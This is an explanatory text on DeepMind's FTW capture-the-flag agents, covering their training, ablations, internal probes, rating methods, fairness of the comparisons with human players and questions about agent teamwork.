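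Copying spreads a good discovery quickly, but *population-based training* is greedy, meaning it favours whatever performs best now. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the example of the learning rate. A good schedule chosen by hand often keeps it high for much of the training, but lowering it can bring a quick improvement, so the population may lower it too soon and end up with worse networks. The population could also discard reward values that would have helped later. Copying also makes the thirty agents more alike, which removes some of the benefit of training so many. In 2017 experiments on Atari games, Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results, while twenty or more gave consistent gains. The FTW preprint lists both greediness and the difficulty of keeping a population diverse among the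 method's limitations.

### The cost of training

Each agent played about 450,000 matches, or two billion steps. With four players per match, the population of thirty must have played more than three million matches in total. Playing them at normal speed, 1,920 at a time, would take about six days. Each network received roughly 600,000 updates over the whole run.

Matches and learning ran at the same time on different machines, so players often used a slightly outdated copy of their network. A method called V-trace corrected for this by giving less weight to actions that the current network was less likely to choose than the outdated copy.

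According to DeepMind's curves, the FTW agents passed the average human player after about 100,000 matches each and the stronger human players after about 180,000. Playing 100,000 matches takes almost a year of continuous play.

### Which parts mattered

Jaderberg and colleagues trained four simpler versions of the agent to find out what each part contributed. The simplest trained by self-play and received a reward only at the end of the match. It learned nothing useful, and its Elo rating stayed close to a random agent's, roughly 500, while FTW reached nearly 1,600. Another version also trained by self-play but received Quake's standard points as rewards. It became competent but levelled off below the stronger humans.

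The versions differ more clearly on a test called two-player fetch. Two copies of an agent collected flags on an unfamiliar indoor map with no opponents, and the score was the average number of flags over thousands of matches. None of the agents in this table had trained on the task.

| Version | Training partners | Rewards | Memory | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake's points | Copies of itself | Quake's points | One recurrent network | 9 |
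| Population with Quake's points | Other agents | Quake's points | One recurrent network | 14 |
| FTW without the two speeds | Other agents | Learned values | One recurrent network | 23 |
| Full FTW | Other agents | Learned values | Fast and slow networks, external memory | 37 |

Quake's scripted bots scored 14, and a full FTW agent trained only on fetch scored 44. Every addition helped. The largest gain came with the change of memory, which makes sense because the task requires finding the same two places repeatedly. However, fetch involves no tagging or defence, so the relative sizes of the gains may differ in a real match.

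Some of the steps also changed more than one thing. Moving from self-play to a population gave the agent more varied partners but also introduced automatic tuning of the learning rate and other settings. The gain from 9 to 14 could have come from either. The last step replaced a single ordinary recurrent network with the whole FTW memory, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the two speeds and how much from the external table.

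Training with the match result as the only reward failed, but this finding is similarly limited because Jaderberg and colleagues tested it only with self-play. A population might have done better. But because future rewards were steeply discounted, the result would still have had almost no effect on most actions, and selection would have struggled to identify better agents if none ever won by skill.

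### What researchers found inside the agent

To find out what information the trained network held, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the match, such as "Do I have the flag?" They asked each one about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features. The game engine supplied the correct answers, and a *linear probe* tried to predict them from the agent's internal state:

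P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·h + b))

Here h is the list of numbers in the agent's recurrent networks, v is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training the probe changes v and b but not the agent. The probes used 4.5 million game situations, and the researchers tested the probes on matches not used in training.

The probe scored 91% on FTW and 70% on the self-play agent with Quake's points at detecting whether both flags were stray, meaning dropped away from their bases. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random moment when both flags are stray above a random moment when they aren't both stray, so guessing gives 50%. This is hard to detect because an agent rarely sees two dropped flags at once and has to combine information from different moments or from the display.

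During training, facts about the agent's own base became readable first, followed by facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Facts about tagging and the teammate became readable later.

Some information ended up in single units of the network, including one that was active when the agent's teammate held the flag. After 45,000 matches this information was spread over many units, but by about 200,000 it could be read from a single unit. Jaderberg and colleagues counted a unit as selective if a simple threshold on its activity answered a yes-or-no question about the game correctly more than 97% of the time. FTW had four such units and the self-play agent had two. Accuracy is a generous measure for rare events, though, since always answering "no" is 97% accurate for something that is true 3% of the time.

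The external memory provides more direct evidence, because researchers can record which slots an agent reads. At the start of a match on a new indoor map, FTW mostly recalled its recent path. Once it had found the entrances to both bases, it mainly recalled what it had stored there. This pattern held on average across 1,000 generated maps and developed gradually during training. The agent may have used these memories to find the entrances again, but the recordings alone don't prove that it did.

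### What a linear probe shows

A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can extract information from a network, but not whether the network uses that information. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of such methods in language research, Belinkov (2021) calls this one of their main limitations. He describes experiments in which probes recovered a property of sentences even from networks trained on data where the property was useless for the task.

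Some of the apparent knowledge may also come from the probe itself. A common check is to train a second probe on random labels, which it can predict only by memorising. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether representations in language models contained the colour of an object. Its probes seemed to succeed on six models, but the control probes did at least as well every time, so the results were not evidence that the representations contained the colour. Those probes were nonlinear, with 1,024 hidden units. FTW's linear probes had far less capacity to memorise and learned from millions of examples, so this problem is probably less serious for them.

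Jaderberg and colleagues also probed an FTW network with random weights, which is a useful comparison because even an untrained network passes on some information from its input. The comparison with self-play is less clean because FTW's probe could read the states of two networks and the self-play probe only one, which may have made the FTW probe's task easier. Another useful baseline would be a probe that works directly from the recent images, actions and rewards. If that probe could tell from the last few rewards and the flag display that a teammate had the flag, finding the same fact inside the agent would be less impressive. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes the general point that a deterministic network can't hold information that was absent from its complete input, so the interesting question is how the network organises and uses what it received.

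Probe results about the future need particularly careful interpretation. If a probe correctly predicts that the agent will soon be in the enemy base, the agent may have planned a route there, or it may just already be running down the last corridor.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) went beyond probing to test whether an agent uses the information that probes find. Their agent plays Sokoban, a fully visible puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. They were far more accurate when given the agent's internal state than when given the board itself, so the agent had already computed much of this information. Bush and colleagues then altered the internal representation of the plan and could steer the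 agent into carrying out a different one, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the information. Jaderberg and colleagues reported no comparable intervention on FTW, so their probes show that it encoded a good deal about the match but not which parts of that information guided its play.

### How play changed during training

To study behaviour without deciding in advance what to look for, Jaderberg and colleagues cut recorded matches into two-second clips. They described each step of a clip with 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent was in its own base or could see an opponent. A network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a statistical method then sorted the clips into 32 groups. The researchers looked at the groups and named some of them according to their own interpretation of the behaviour.

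Early in training, the agents began to wait regularly in the opponents' base for the opponents' flag to reappear. Around the middle of training, they followed teammates very often, but they later mostly stopped, which is relevant to whether they were cooperating. Near the end, they defended their home base more often.

The reward values changed over the same period. The reward for picking up the enemy flag started large and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. A larger penalty should encourage defence, but the timing can't establish that it did, because the policies, opponents and rewards were all changing together. Testing that would require training agents with the old penalty against the same opponents.

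The full agent also developed a habit of waiting in the enemy base, which the version without the two speeds never did. FTW's play was most similar to human play after about 200,000 matches, less than halfway through training. The agents kept improving after that, but their mix of behaviours became less like that of humans.

### Later agents and the question of reproduction

DeepMind soon used population-based multi-agent training elsewhere, including in AlphaStar, its agent for StarCraft II. The closest follow-up on capture the flag itself came in 2020. Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues (2020), in *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the rest of FTW's training and replaced only the recurrent part. Their agent, PPR, has one slow network and three fast ones:

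- *Perception* sees recent images and passes a summary to the slow network, but has no access to long-term memory.
- *Prediction* has the slow network's memory and the latest actions and rewards, but no images.
- *Reaction* has both the memory and the images, and it alone controls the player.

Each of the three produces a policy, and training adds a penalty for disagreement between them:

L = d(π, π′) + d(π, π″) + d(π′, π″)

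where d measures the difference between two policies. To agree with the others, the prediction network needs useful information from the slow network, and this gives the slow network a reason to store it. The danger is that an agent can also reduce disagreement by becoming predictable, which is a bad habit in a shooter. Stooke and colleagues met this problem during development and reduced it by applying the penalty to only some of the training batches.

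An agent with a single ordinary recurrent network won 50% of its matches against fairly strong scripted bots. The new arrangement without the penalty won 62%, and the complete PPR agent won nearly 90% after 1.5 billion steps. This experiment is a cleaner test of memory design than the original FTW comparison because the rest of the training stayed the same. The results support combining fast and slow memory, but suggest that doing so helps only modestly unless something trains the slow network to be useful. The experiment didn't include FTW's own memory, so it doesn't show which design is better.

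Other researchers reduced the hardware needed for this kind of training. *Sample Factory* (Petrenko, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that keeps all the parts of a single computer busy, so that neither the game nor the learning has to wait for the other. The system trained agents for two-player Doom duels, using a set-up modelled on FTW. Eight agents trained on one server with 36 processor cores and four graphics cards, collecting about 18 years of game experience between them. As with FTW, the agents learned from rewards for events within the match, while selection within the population favoured agents that won.

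Petrenko and colleagues then matched the best of these self-play agents against the best from a population trained only on scripted bots. The bot-trained agents beat the strongest bots every time, but in 100 duels the self-play agent won 78, lost 3 and drew 19. Petrenko and colleagues conclude that the bot-trained agent had adapted too closely to one kind of opponent. The result is good evidence for training against learning opponents, but it doesn't show how much training in a population helped, since both agents came from populations of eight. The self-play agents were still weaker than expert humans, who can also use sound to locate an opponent.

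No group outside DeepMind appears to have published a full reproduction of FTW. PPR comes closest, but DeepMind ran that experiment too, and two of the main FTW researchers took part. *Sample Factory* independently supports combining a population, frequent rewards and selection for winning, but it used a different game without teammates, and its agents lacked FTW's memory. A 2025 review by Li and colleagues still centred its account of Quake III Arena on the original agent.

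The obstacle to reproducing FTW was probably the amount of computing required, at least at first, since Beattie and colleagues' DeepMind Lab is publicly available. On a server with 36 cores and one graphics card, Petrenko and colleagues reached about 42,000 frames a second in a single-player DeepMind Lab level. FTW's thirty agents used around 240 billion frames in total, counting each repeated action as four. At that speed, training would take a little over two months on one such machine, and probably longer with four players in each match and FTW's larger memory. That is a lot of computing for a single run, and a proper reproduction would need several, including runs of the simpler versions.

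## What do win rates measure, and how fair are comparisons with people?

The claim that FTW plays better than experienced people rests on win rates and on Elo ratings fitted to match results. Both depend on who else was playing, on which maps and under what limits. A rating is supposed to predict future matches, so a good way to understand it is to find cases where its predictions fail.

### From team results to individual ratings

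In chess, Elo's formula predicts a result from the difference between two players' ratings. In capture the flag only teams win or lose, but researchers want a rating for each agent. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore relied on the same assumption as FTW's copying rule, that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings:

P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D = (sum of blue's ratings) − (sum of red's ratings)

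The researchers chose the ratings that made the observed results most likely, counting a draw as half a win. To anchor the scale, they set the rating of the second-strongest of Quake's five levels of scripted bot at 1000.

Suppose two players rated 1200 and 800 meet two players each rated 1000. Both teams add up to 2000, so the difference D is 0 and the predicted chance of winning is 50%. The formula has no term for how well teammates play together, so the prediction is the same whether the stronger player covers for the weaker one or the weaker one keeps losing flags that the stronger one has fetched. If the mixed pair wins 70% of these matches because the two play well together, changing their individual ratings to fit that result would also change the predictions for every other team they join.

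The assumption saves a lot of measurement, though. Thirty agents can form 465 different pairs, including pairs of two copies of the same agent, and thirty ratings give a prediction for all 107,880 possible matches between two different pairs. Jaderberg and colleagues also drew all four players in an evaluation match at random, so each agent's rating averages over many teammates as well as many opponents. The rating estimates what an agent adds to a random team, which may differ from how well it plays with a partner that suits it.

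### Agents that beat one another in a circle

Suppose agent A beats agent B in 70% of their matches, B beats agent C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Each agent wins half its matches, so Elo rates all three as equal and predicts 50% for every pairing. All three predictions are wrong, and playing more matches will not improve them. These results are *non-transitive*, meaning that A usually beats B and B usually beats C, but A does not usually beat C. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case, where each of the three win rates is 100%.

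Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the exact condition for Elo to be able to predict every result. For any three players, it must be true that

ln(p_AB / p_BA) + ln(p_BC / p_CB) + ln(p_CA / p_AC) = 0

where p_AB is the probability that A beats B. In the circle above, each term is ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85, so the sum is about 2.54. For Elo to be right, A would have to beat C about 84% of the time.

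Circles also occur between real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues rated eight Go programs, three of which formed a circle. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network (which estimates who is winning) and the other a policy network (which proposes moves). The third was Zen, a rival program.

| Result | Actual frequency | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
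|---|---|---|---|
| Value-network AlphaGo beats policy-network AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy-network AlphaGo beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value-network AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from an extension in which each player has a rating r and also two coordinates, x and y:

P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ + xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u)

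The two coordinates describe a player's style. Three players with equal ratings, placed 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, would each have about a 70% chance of beating the next, as in the example. But adding two coordinates per program makes any set of results easier to fit, so a better fit to eight programs is only weak evidence that the method would predict new matches well.

### Which opponents are in the pool

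Ratings also change with the choice of opponents. If an exact copy of B joins the circle, A has two opponents it usually beats and one it usually loses to. If every pair plays equally often, Elo puts A about 35 points above B, and C about 35 points below B. These ratings predict that A will beat C 60% of the time, although A still loses to C 70% of the time. With very many copies of B, the prediction rises to about 84%.

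Balduzzi and colleagues warn that this can cause problems in population-based training, which copies agents by design. An FTW agent could have spread because it played well against a style that happened to be common in the population, even if it was weak against rarer styles.

A simple average of win rates has the same weakness. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022), which calls FTW's team formula "Decomposed Elo", points out that averaging assumes every available opponent is equally likely. Real opponents would favour their strongest strategies.

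Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging* as a remedy. It is based on a game in which two people each pick an agent from the pool to play for them. In the circle, the only choice that an opponent can't exploit is to pick A, B and C with a probability of one third each. These probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither person can gain by changing their own. An agent's score is its expected result against an opponent drawn with those probabilities. If B has a copy, the two Bs get a sixth each and nobody's score changes. The drawback is that an agent that beats every other agent gets all the probability, so the other agents' scores depend entirely on how they do against it.

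The choice of evaluation method can change whether agents appear to outperform people. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published Atari scores, humans tied with the best agents of 2018, which suggested to them that agents had not yet surpassed people across those games.

Nash averaging works only for two sides with opposed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends its protection against copies to games with more players and to games in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. α-Rank instead models a population that keeps switching to better strategies, and rates each strategy by the share of time the population spends on it in the long run. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) develops a voting approach in which the agents' ranking on each task is treated as a ballot. Elo remains in wide use. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026)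 mentions Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models from people's preferences between pairs of answers.

For a small pool, researchers can publish the win rate for every pairing alongside the ratings, so that readers can see any circles, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

### How common are circles?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games like Quake contain extraordinarily long circles of strategies, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose each player can send the other n bits of information through their moves while both can still win or lose. Then 2ⁿ numbered strategies can follow any table of which should beat which, including one that arranges them all in a single circle. Each strategy spells out its own number in its opening moves, reads its opponent's number, looks up the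 pair in the table, and plays to win or to lose accordingly. Czarnecki and colleagues estimate that ten minutes of Quake allows at least 36,000 bits, which would give a circle of at least 2^36,000 strategies.

No sensible player would use these strategies, so we can learn little about ordinary matches from the proof. Czarnecki and colleagues have a more useful hypothesis about ordinary play. They expect a game that people enjoy to be shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in a cycle. Such a game would have few ways to play extremely well, few ways to lose to everyone, and many ways to be mediocre.

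To test this, they generated about 1,000 computer players for each of several games, mostly small board games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and also used the agents from DeepMind's StarCraft II project. These games showed the expected shape, but some artificial games did not, including Blotto, in which players divide their forces between battlefields. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in chess play grouped by Elo rating. The board-game players were search programs with different settings, some built to lose, so they may not resemble the opponents an agent would meet in practice. For capture the flag, the shape remains a conjecture. If it is correct, a win rate between two middling agents may mostly reflect their styles, while one between two very strong agents is better evidence of skill.

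### Forty people against the agents

DeepMind's forty human players took part in five tournaments of eight players each. They read the rules, played two practice matches against medium-strength bots, and then played seven matches with randomly assigned teammates and opponents. These could be other people, full FTW agents, or FTW agents without the two speeds of memory. Nobody knew which players were agents, and the players were not allowed to communicate. The maps were new to both people and agents.

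On average, a pair of people captured 16 fewer flags per match than a pair of FTW agents, or more than three fewer per minute. People beat two FTW agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning.

Because seven matches per person are too few for reliable individual ratings, Jaderberg and colleagues pooled the best eight of their forty experienced players as "strong" and the other 32 as "average". They chose the strong group from results in the same tournaments, so some of the eight probably owed their place partly to luck. "Strong" is relative to this group and does not imply professional standard.

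The ban on communication also favoured the agents. They had no way to talk anyway, while the human teams lost something they know how to use. Each agent had also practised this version of the game far more than any of the people had. The result is good evidence that FTW would beat people like these under these conditions, but the size of the gap partly reflects unequal practice.

### How much was speed and aim?

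A player can win at capture the flag by making better decisions or just by tagging opponents more quickly and accurately. Jaderberg and colleagues measured the time between an opponent first coming into view at close range and the player's attempt to tag them. FTW averaged 258 milliseconds and people averaged 559, or 233 and 627 for successful tags. These are not pure reaction times, because a player may have to turn first or may decide to wait. FTW hit with 80% of its attempts, compared with 48% for people.

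People were better at long range. They made 17% of their tags from more than five map units away, while the agents made only 0.5% of theirs from that distance. The likely cause is the agents' small image, which spreads a 90-degree view across 84 pixels. Each pixel covers about one degree, so a distant opponent is barely visible.

Jaderberg and colleagues then made the trained agents worse at tagging, without retraining them, and played them against medium-strength bots. When they cancelled enough successful tags to reduce accuracy from 80% to 40%, the agents' chance of winning fell from about 100% to 90%. In another test, they cancelled tag attempts at random so that successful tags took longer. The win rate did not change when a successful tag took 375 milliseconds on average, but it fell to 85% at 448 milliseconds.

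When its accuracy was reduced to a level similar to people's, FTW still won more often than people did, but its average margin in flags was about the same as theirs. This suggests that better aim explains much of the 16-flag gap. However, the agents had no chance to adapt their play to the handicap, so the test may underestimate how well an agent with poorer aim could do.

DeepMind avoided that problem in a later experiment by training new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds, or four agent steps, late. Strong human players won only 21% of the time against them. If the delay adds to the original agents' 258 milliseconds, the new agents would have taken about 525 milliseconds to attempt a tag, close to the human average. So faster reactions can't fully explain FTW's success. But the delay doesn't directly limit accuracy, so the experiment can't show how the agents would do against people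 if their aim were also human-like.

### Searching for a weakness

A high win rate against ordinary opponents doesn't show how an agent would do against someone who has studied it. The *exploitability* of a policy π measures how badly it does against the opponent best suited to beating it. In a game with two equal sides, and counting a draw as half a win, it is

exploitability(π) = max P(π′ beats π) − 1/2

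where the maximum is over every possible opposing policy π′. Nobody can try them all, so a search for weaknesses gives only a lower bound. If it finds nothing, the agent may be robust or the search may have been too short.

Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other freely, looked for ways to beat two FTW agents on one complex map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours of practice, they could win consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' favourite routes and worked out how to capture flags while avoiding the agents. When the map changed every match, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

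The agents' policies were fixed, so they could not learn from losing to the same plan. The testers' success also depended on the map staying the same. This is a good reason to report results on fixed and changing maps separately, since no single pair of ratings could describe both. But the evidence that FTW is robust on changing maps is limited. It comes from two people, and the published percentages are consistent with as few as 16 games, of which the testers won four and drew one. In that case, a 95% confidence interval for the testers' win rate would be about 7% to 52%.

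OpenAI tested its agent on far more people. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a strategy game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a structure in the other's base. On April 13, 2019, it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) accepts that such a win does not prove that an agent can handle everything people might try. OpenAI therefore let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Its 42 losses were to 29 different teams.

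OpenAI counted 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins, but leaving these out lowers the win rate only from 99.4% to 99.0%. A bigger problem is that the overall win rate hides how the losses were distributed. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) mentions one team that beat the AI ten times in a row. If every game had carried the average 0.6% chance of a human win, such a run would have been practically impossible. The team must have been much stronger than most or have found a weakness it could use repeatedly.

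In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to find such weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by leading it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn the method and beat these programs consistently without a computer's help.

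Wang and colleagues found that the weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested several defences, including further rounds of training against attackers and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

These results complicate the picture of the spinning top. The attacking program plays so badly that a competent human would probably beat it. Since the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats the human, the three would form a cycle that includes one of the strongest programs in the world. A program can therefore have far better average results than any person and still be far from unbeatable.

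In the published tests, FTW never faced an attacker trained to beat it. Two testers with a few hours can notice a favourite route, but an attacker can try millions of odd behaviours during training. Changing the maps might not protect FTW, since the attacker could also practise on changing maps.

### What "fair" could mean

Canaan and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of fairness between people and machines. The table applies each to DeepMind's tournament.

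| Kind of fairness | What it requires | In the capture-the-flag tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The same information | People had a sharper, smoother picture, while agents also received a reward signal for events |
| Output | The same actions, speed and precision | People had finer controls, but agents tagged faster and more accurately |
| Experience | The same amount of practice | Agents had played about 450,000 matches, while people had two practice matches and their experience of other games |
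| Knowledge | The same access to what others know about the game | People read the rules, while the agents' designers chose which events were good or bad |
| Compute | The same computing power | There is no agreed way to compare a brain with a processor |
| Psychological | The same exposure to nerves and tiredness | These affected only people |
| Common sense | The same knowledge of the wider world | Only people already knew what a flag or a doorway was |

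Canaan and colleagues argue that a completely fair contest would require a machine that was essentially a flesh-and-blood human. They also point out that people praise a human player for knowing more about a game or staying calm under pressure, but may call the same advantages unfair in a machine.

Complete fairness is probably impossible, but a comparison can still be informative. Which differences matter depends on the claim. Quick and accurate tagging counts as part of FTW's skill if the claim is only that it wins matches. But to show that FTW has better tactics than people, researchers need to make speed and aim as equal as possible before comparing results. The delayed agents were a step toward this.

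OpenAI Five had a much larger advantage in its input. Instead of the screen, it received about 16,000 values from the game at every step, including the positions and health of all the units its team could see. Berner and colleagues tried to include only information that a human player could get, but a person has to move around the map and click on units to find it, while OpenAI Five received it all at once. They chose this input because they wanted to study strategy instead of vision, and because producing images for every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. They do not believe that this choice significantly biased the comparison with people, but they report no match in which the agent had to look for the information as a person does.

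OpenAI Five also had an advantage in carrying out actions, because it could select an ability and its target directly, while a human player has to press keys and aim a mouse. One critic, Mike Cook, noted that although the agents' nominal reaction time was 200 milliseconds, they interrupted spells and coordinated attacks in ways that looked impossible for people. Knowing the exact distance to every enemy would make this easier even without faster reactions.

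The game was also narrower than the one professionals play. OpenAI Five supported 17 of the 117 heroes and left out some items, and its heroes bought items according to hand-written rules. OG was limited to the same heroes but had years of experience with a wider game. The match shows that OpenAI Five could beat the best human team at a restricted version of Dota 2. It is weaker evidence that the agent's strategy was better, because nobody separated the effect of strategy from the advantages of the interface.

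DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, in private matches in which it could view the whole map at once, except for areas its own units could not see. When DeepMind then required it to move a camera around the map as a person does, it lost a live match to MaNa. The loss is consistent with the wider view having helped, but one match against an opponent who had played AlphaStar before is little evidence either way.

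Critics objected mainly to how efficiently AlphaStar controlled many units at once. Limiting its number of actions only partly solves this problem. An agent allowed 300 actions a minute could still make twenty of them in one decisive second. All of its actions could also be useful, whereas a human player's total includes repeated and misplaced clicks. A fairer limit would restrict short bursts and precision as well as average speed. However, Canaan and colleagues cite the argument that researchers want agents to use such strengths, since controlling many things at once may be valuable outside games.

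On November 25, 2025, Elon Musk proposed a contest with stricter limits on the AI. In 2026, Grok 5, a forthcoming model from his company xAI, would play the best human team at League of Legends, a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2. PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends* reported that the model would watch the monitor through a camera with vision no better than a person's, and that its reaction time and click rate would be capped. VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* reported that it would also have no direct access to the game's code or data. The world champions, T1, said they were ready, and Sheep Esports reported that a co-founder of the game's publisher had offered to discuss the idea.

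Grok 5 was not available when Musk made the challenge, and Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) reported that the model was expected in the first quarter of 2026. The match does not appear to have taken place by early December 2026.

Musk's conditions would make Grok's input and output closer to a human player's than OpenAI Five's were. But as reported, they don't limit how much Grok could practise or how accurately it could click. They also don't specify whether one model would control all five characters or five copies would have to coordinate as a human team does.

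## Do the agents cooperate?

A team can win because its members work well together or because each of them plays well. Win rates alone can't separate these explanations. DeepMind's ratings can't either, because DeepMind fitted them to match results by assuming that a team's skill is the sum of its members' skills. To find out whether agents cooperate, researchers have to change something about the team, such as who is on it or whether its members can exchange messages, and keep the rest of the game the same.

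### What a winning team may show

| What the team shows | Example in capture the flag | Observation that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual skill | A player can fetch flags without help | The player does as well beside a weak scripted bot as beside a good partner |
| Division of labour | One player carries a flag home while the other waits for the next one | Teammates do different jobs at the same moment more often than chance would predict |
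| Adaptation to a particular teammate | A player starts to defend after finding that their partner never does | In the same situation, the player acts differently with partners who have behaved differently before |
| Communication | A defender tells a teammate which way the flag carrier went | The team does worse when researchers block its messages or replace them with messages from another match |

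Teammates can end up doing different jobs by chance, so any measure of division of labour should be compared with the chance level. If two players ignore each other and each spend half the match attacking and half defending, they will be doing different jobs about half the time. If the figure is 90%, they are probably coordinating. Researchers can estimate the chance level by pairing each player's record with the record of a player from a different match on the same map.

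An agent can divide the work with any partner, without learning anything about them, by always going to whichever base the partner is not in. Adapting to a partner would mean treating a reliable defender differently from an unreliable one, even when both are in the same place. Researchers could test for this by switching the partner halfway through a match and checking whether the agent's play changes over the next minute or so.

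### FTW as a teammate

DeepMind first trained its agents in fixed pairs, and one of the two could "basically become a freeloader" and sit in a corner, Jaderberg told Lu (2019) in *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players*. If the idle agent still earned a reward when its teammate captured a flag, it had little reason to join in. DeepMind responded by pairing agents at random, so that none could depend on the same active partner in every match.

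The trained agents also won with human teammates, despite never having played with people in training, which is good evidence that they did not need a familiar partner. Wojciech Czarnecki of DeepMind went further, saying in The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019) that the agents could "adapt to teammates with arbitrary skills". But an agent with one fixed way of playing that suits most partners would also win these matches. Jaderberg and colleagues report no test of whether FTW changed how it treated a partner based on that partner's earlier play in the match.

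The evidence for division of labour is better. The New York Times described agents that ran to the opponents' base when a teammate was about to score, because a new flag appears there as soon as the captured one reaches their own. Permanent specialists were unlikely to emerge because teammates changed from match to match and weaker agents copied stronger ones. IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind Gets Software Agents to Work Together* also notes this limit. The agents therefore had to divide the work during the match.

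It is less clear why agents mostly stopped following their teammates later in training. DeepMind interprets this as a sign that they had learned to cooperate "in a more complementary manner", with each doing something different. The increase in base defence near the end of training fits that account, but agents that had learned to ignore their teammates would also stop following them. Jaderberg and colleagues counted how often each behaviour occurred, which doesn't show whether one agent defended while the other attacked.

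Two-player fetch, the version without opponents, could measure division of labour quite directly, because there is only one flag to collect. If the walk between the bases takes ten seconds, a lone agent needs twenty seconds for each flag and collects fifteen in five minutes. Two agents that run side by side also collect fifteen, since only one of them can carry the flag. If they take turns, one walking out while the other carries the flag home, they collect almost thirty. A pair's score divided by a single agent's score would range from about 1, for no useful division of labour, to about 2.

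Pairs of FTW agents averaged 37 flags, more than pairs of the simpler versions. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a coordination strategy that only the full FTW agent learned. But they report scores only for pairs, and an agent that finds its way through a maze faster also collects more flags, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the difference came from coordination.

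DeepMind reports that people in its tournament rated the agents as more collaborative than the human participants, and PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* adds that most of the teammates people preferred were machines. Nobody knew which players were agents, so bias for or against machines can't explain the ratings. But people may have favoured teammates who helped them win, since a teammate who often captures flags probably seems collaborative even if they ignore their partner. DeepMind's summary doesn't include the survey's questions or figures. A more informative survey would compare agents and people of similar playing strength.

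The mixed teams provide even weaker evidence of cooperation. A person and an agent together had a 5% chance of beating two agents, while two people never beat them. DeepMind's rating formula can explain this without assuming any teamwork. A 5% chance corresponds to a gap of about 510 points between the teams, which would be the gap between the person and the agent they replaced. Two people would then be about 1,020 points behind and have a 0.3% chance of winning, so it isn't surprising that they won no matches in a small tournament. The result shows that an agent can still win with a human partner, but not that the two did better together than their separate abilities would predict.

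### The objections in 2019

Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, told the New York Times that the agents were not really collaborating. They responded to events in the game but did not send each other messages the way human players do. Riedl also said that "strategy and coordination in Quake are simple". PBS and MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's AI has used teamwork to beat humans at a first-person shooter* also reported that the agents did not exchange messages.

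Jaderberg did not want to define teamwork but gave an example. An agent would wait in the opponents' base for the flag to appear, which he said "is only possible if it is relying on its teammates".

Collaboration doesn't seem to require messages, since people can divide up a job silently by watching each other. If it did, the people in DeepMind's tournament didn't collaborate either, because the rules did not allow them to talk. Relying on a teammate to bring the flag home, as in Jaderberg's example, is a fair case of division of labour. But it takes little knowledge of that teammate, because almost any competent player will try to bring the flag home.

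Riedl's remark about simple coordination is therefore the more serious objection. The display shows each player what has happened to the flags, and a few sensible rules about where to go next may be enough to coordinate. The professional testers who beat FTW on a fixed map coordinated their captures by talking. This suggests that communication can help in this game, but nobody tested how the professionals played without it.

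### Swapping teammates

*Ad hoc teamwork* is cooperation with teammates one has never trained or planned with. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the research to Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and the formal definition to Stone and colleagues in 2010. Training with a varied population, as DeepMind did, has become one of the main approaches, according to *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026).

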